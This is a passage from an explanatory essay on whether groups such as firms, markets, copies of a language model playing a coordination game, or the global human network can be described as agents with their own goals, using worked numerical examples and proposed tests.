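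The group-level goal may still be the better choice because it is shorter. Suppose we watch 1,000 traders respond to shortages. A group-level goal described by four numbers correctly predicts whether output will rise in 90 per cent of cases, while a model with two numbers for each trader is right in 95 per cent. At 10 bits per number, the goal takes 40 bits to describe and the model takes 20,000. The model's greater accuracy saves about 0.18 bits per prediction, so the group-level goal is the better choice unless we have more than roughly 110,000 observations.

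A short description need not involve a goal. The temperature and pressure of a gas summarise the motion of its molecules, but nobody attributes a goal to the gas. The group-level goal therefore has to explain the group's behaviour better than a simple group-level mechanism does, as well as better than a model of the members.

Sometimes a group has a goal that none of its members has. Kenton and colleagues describe a learning program with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic tries to estimate accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest estimate. A firm could work similarly, with analysts who want their profit forecasts to be right and a manager who always follows the highest forecast. If customers' tastes change, the analysts revise their forecasts and the firm changes its plan, while the manager's rule stays the same. The firm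 adjusts its plans to make a profit, even if nobody in it cares about profit. Kenton and colleagues hold that we can accurately describe such a system either as two agents or, in less detail, as one.

Their procedure can also merge agents by mistake. When they applied it to a person and a robot with the same utility function, it attributed every decision to a single agent. A group that looks like one agent may therefore just have members who want the same thing.

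Replacing a group's members gives another kind of evidence. If a firm keeps choosing profitable plans after replacing all its staff, a model of the original staff no longer predicts its choices, but the goal of profit still does. However, the new staff may behave like the old staff because the firm pays them for the same results. A tougher test would be to hire people with different aims and see whether the firm's rules still led to the same choices.

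Recovery after a disturbance is weak evidence of a group-level goal, since a marble also returns to the bottom of its bowl. It is stronger evidence if the group finds a new route when someone blocks the old one. Even then, we need cases where the group's supposed goal and the members' own interests would lead to different behaviour. In a bank run, each depositor gains by withdrawing early, although together they would do better to wait. If they withdraw, their individual interests predict their behaviour better than the group's interest does. If they wait even though each would gain by withdrawing, a group-level goal or an effective rule becomes a more plausible explanation.

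### Is the invisible hand an agent?

Adam Smith used the phrase "invisible hand" for the way people can serve the public while pursuing their own gain. Markets can look like an agent that resists control and finds new routes to its goal. When a government caps a price, queues and secret payments often appear, and when it bans a trade, goods may travel through intermediaries. People whose currency has collapsed go on trading in foreign money or in goods.

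The bread market from the section on the global brain shows how to test that impression. People traded 100 loaves at a price of 10, but only 92 after a bad harvest. The goal "keep 100 loaves on sale" wrongly predicts a full recovery. A better candidate is to maximise what buyers would pay for the bread minus what it costs the bakers. It correctly predicts both 100 and 92 loaves, but it needs the same four numbers as the rules for supply and demand. Like the thermostat, the market is a borderline case as long as people trade freely.

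The two descriptions make different predictions about a price cap. At a cap of 8 coins in a normal year, bakers supply 88 loaves and buyers want 108. Someone would pay 13 coins for the next loaf, and a baker could make it for 8, so the group-level goal predicts that the market will produce more. If buyers can pay bakers secretly, output may return to 100. But if they can only queue, they will wait until the lost time is worth about 5 coins per loaf, and no more bread will be made. A model of self-interested buyers and bakers predicts either outcome, depending on whether secret payments are easy, while the group-level goal predicts only the rise in output.

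We can also change what a higher price does, as Kenton and colleagues propose. Suppose the bakers have flour for only 80 loaves and everyone knows it. An agent that raised the price to get more bread would stop, because a higher price would no longer bring more. In the market, buyers still bid against each other and the price rises from 10 to 15. The higher price directs the bread to the people who will pay most, so this result is evidence against the goal of supplying more bread, but not against every possible goal.

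Whether a market counts as an agent also depends on where we draw its boundary. If high prices stopped bringing in bread, a government might introduce rationing. The market and its government together could then count as an agent even though the market alone does not, just as a thermostat and its designers do together. For the market alone, the invisible hand is a useful summary where trade is free, but it misleads when what benefits the traders differs from what the supposed goal requires.

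### Coordination among language models

Researchers can run experiments on groups of computer programs that they could never run on an economy. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studied groups of ten copies of OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1. Each copy guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The copies could not communicate, did not know the group's size, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. To succeed, they had to respond differently from each other. For example, if the total is 20 too low and all ten raise their guesses by 4, it becomes 20 too high.

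Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three conditions. Some copies received only the rules, others also received a personality, and the rest received a personality and an instruction to think about what the others might do. One of the measures was

S = I(V_now; V_next) − sum over members of I(X_now; V_next)

where V is the group's error, X is one member's guess, and I is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. A positive S means that the group's error predicts its own next value better than the members do when we count each one separately.

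For example, suppose Alice and Bob each toss a coin every round, and the tosses are linked so that the coins match if they matched in the previous round and differ if they differed. Neither Alice's coin nor Bob's alone helps predict whether the next tosses will match. Knowing whether the current tosses match is enough to predict this with certainty, so S is 1 bit.

Only about 3.5 per cent of the groups gave a significant result individually, fewer than the 5 per cent or so expected by chance. Taken together, however, the results were highly significant in every condition. The evidence must come from weak signals spread over many groups, so it depends heavily on whether the shuffled data Riedl used for comparison fairly represent groups without coordination. A version of the measure corrected for small samples was also above zero in all three conditions.

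The instruction to think about others had a clearer effect on how well members' guesses predicted the group's next error. Three members' guesses predicted it reliably only with that instruction, and even then no better than the best pair among them. Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. Groups did better when their members' guesses both gave overlapping information and complemented each other, but neither property alone predicted success.

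Riedl repeated the experiment with four other language models. Three gave broadly similar results, while the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, largely failed to coordinate. All the experiments used the same guessing game, and Riedl acknowledges that other tasks may give different results.

These measures detect coordination, which a group can have without having a goal of its own. Alice's and Bob's coins, for example, are perfectly coordinated but have no goal. A positive S also doesn't show that a model of the members would fail, because anyone who sees both coins can tell whether they match. In Riedl's groups, the goal came from the instructions. An experimenter could learn more by making some members' guesses count double, giving the group time to learn, and checking whether it changed its division of roles to reach the target. This would apply Kenton's idea to a group, and the experiment would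 be easy to repeat hundreds of times.

### Testing a planet-wide network

To test a goal for the whole human network, such as using as many resources as possible, researchers would first have to choose rival models. One could assume that each government does what its own supporters want, and another could extend the current trend in energy use. Researchers would then record what the goal and each rival model predict before governments decide.

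A single planet provides few decisions to test a goal against. If a proposed goal correctly predicted 18 of 20 yes-or-no decisions, made one a year, it would score about 10.6 bits better than random guessing. But if researchers had picked it from 1,000 equally plausible goals after seeing the decisions, they should subtract about 10 bits for that choice. The remaining 0.6 bits amount to odds of about 3 to 2 in favour of the goal over random guessing, before any comparison with the rival models.

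Experiments on the network's goals would be harder still. MacDermott and colleagues say nobody can calculate MEG from observation alone, because the calculation requires trying out different behaviour in the system's environment. A simulated world economy could stand in for the real one, but the result would be only as reliable as the simulation. Kenton's method requires changing the effects of the network's actions, making sure people know about the change, and waiting for them to adapt. A severed undersea cable or a trade embargo does some of this without anyone planning an experiment, but it usually changes several things at once, and there is no second, unaffected network to compare with.

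Riedl's measure S would also work badly at this scale. It subtracts the information each member separately provides about the group's next state, so information that many members share is subtracted many times. If 8 billion people each provided a billionth of a bit, S would subtract 8 bits. Riedl sorted each group's error into two levels, which can carry at most 1 bit, so the same method would give the planet a negative score however well people coordinated.

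Smaller experiments are more practical. A company that runs a large website could choose some communities at random and change how their visits affect the links they see. Researchers could then check whether the communities found new ways to reach the same information, and whether individual users' interests were enough to explain the change. This would be evidence about those communities, but the rest of the network might behave differently.

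Much of the necessary data is missing or private. Records usually show which policy a government adopted, but often not which alternatives it could have adopted. Companies hold most of the records of what people saw online and what they ignored. A fair model of the members would also need data on what people want and how much money they can spend on it. National networks could serve as separate cases, but they share cables, markets and news, so 100 countries provide far less evidence than 100 independent groups.
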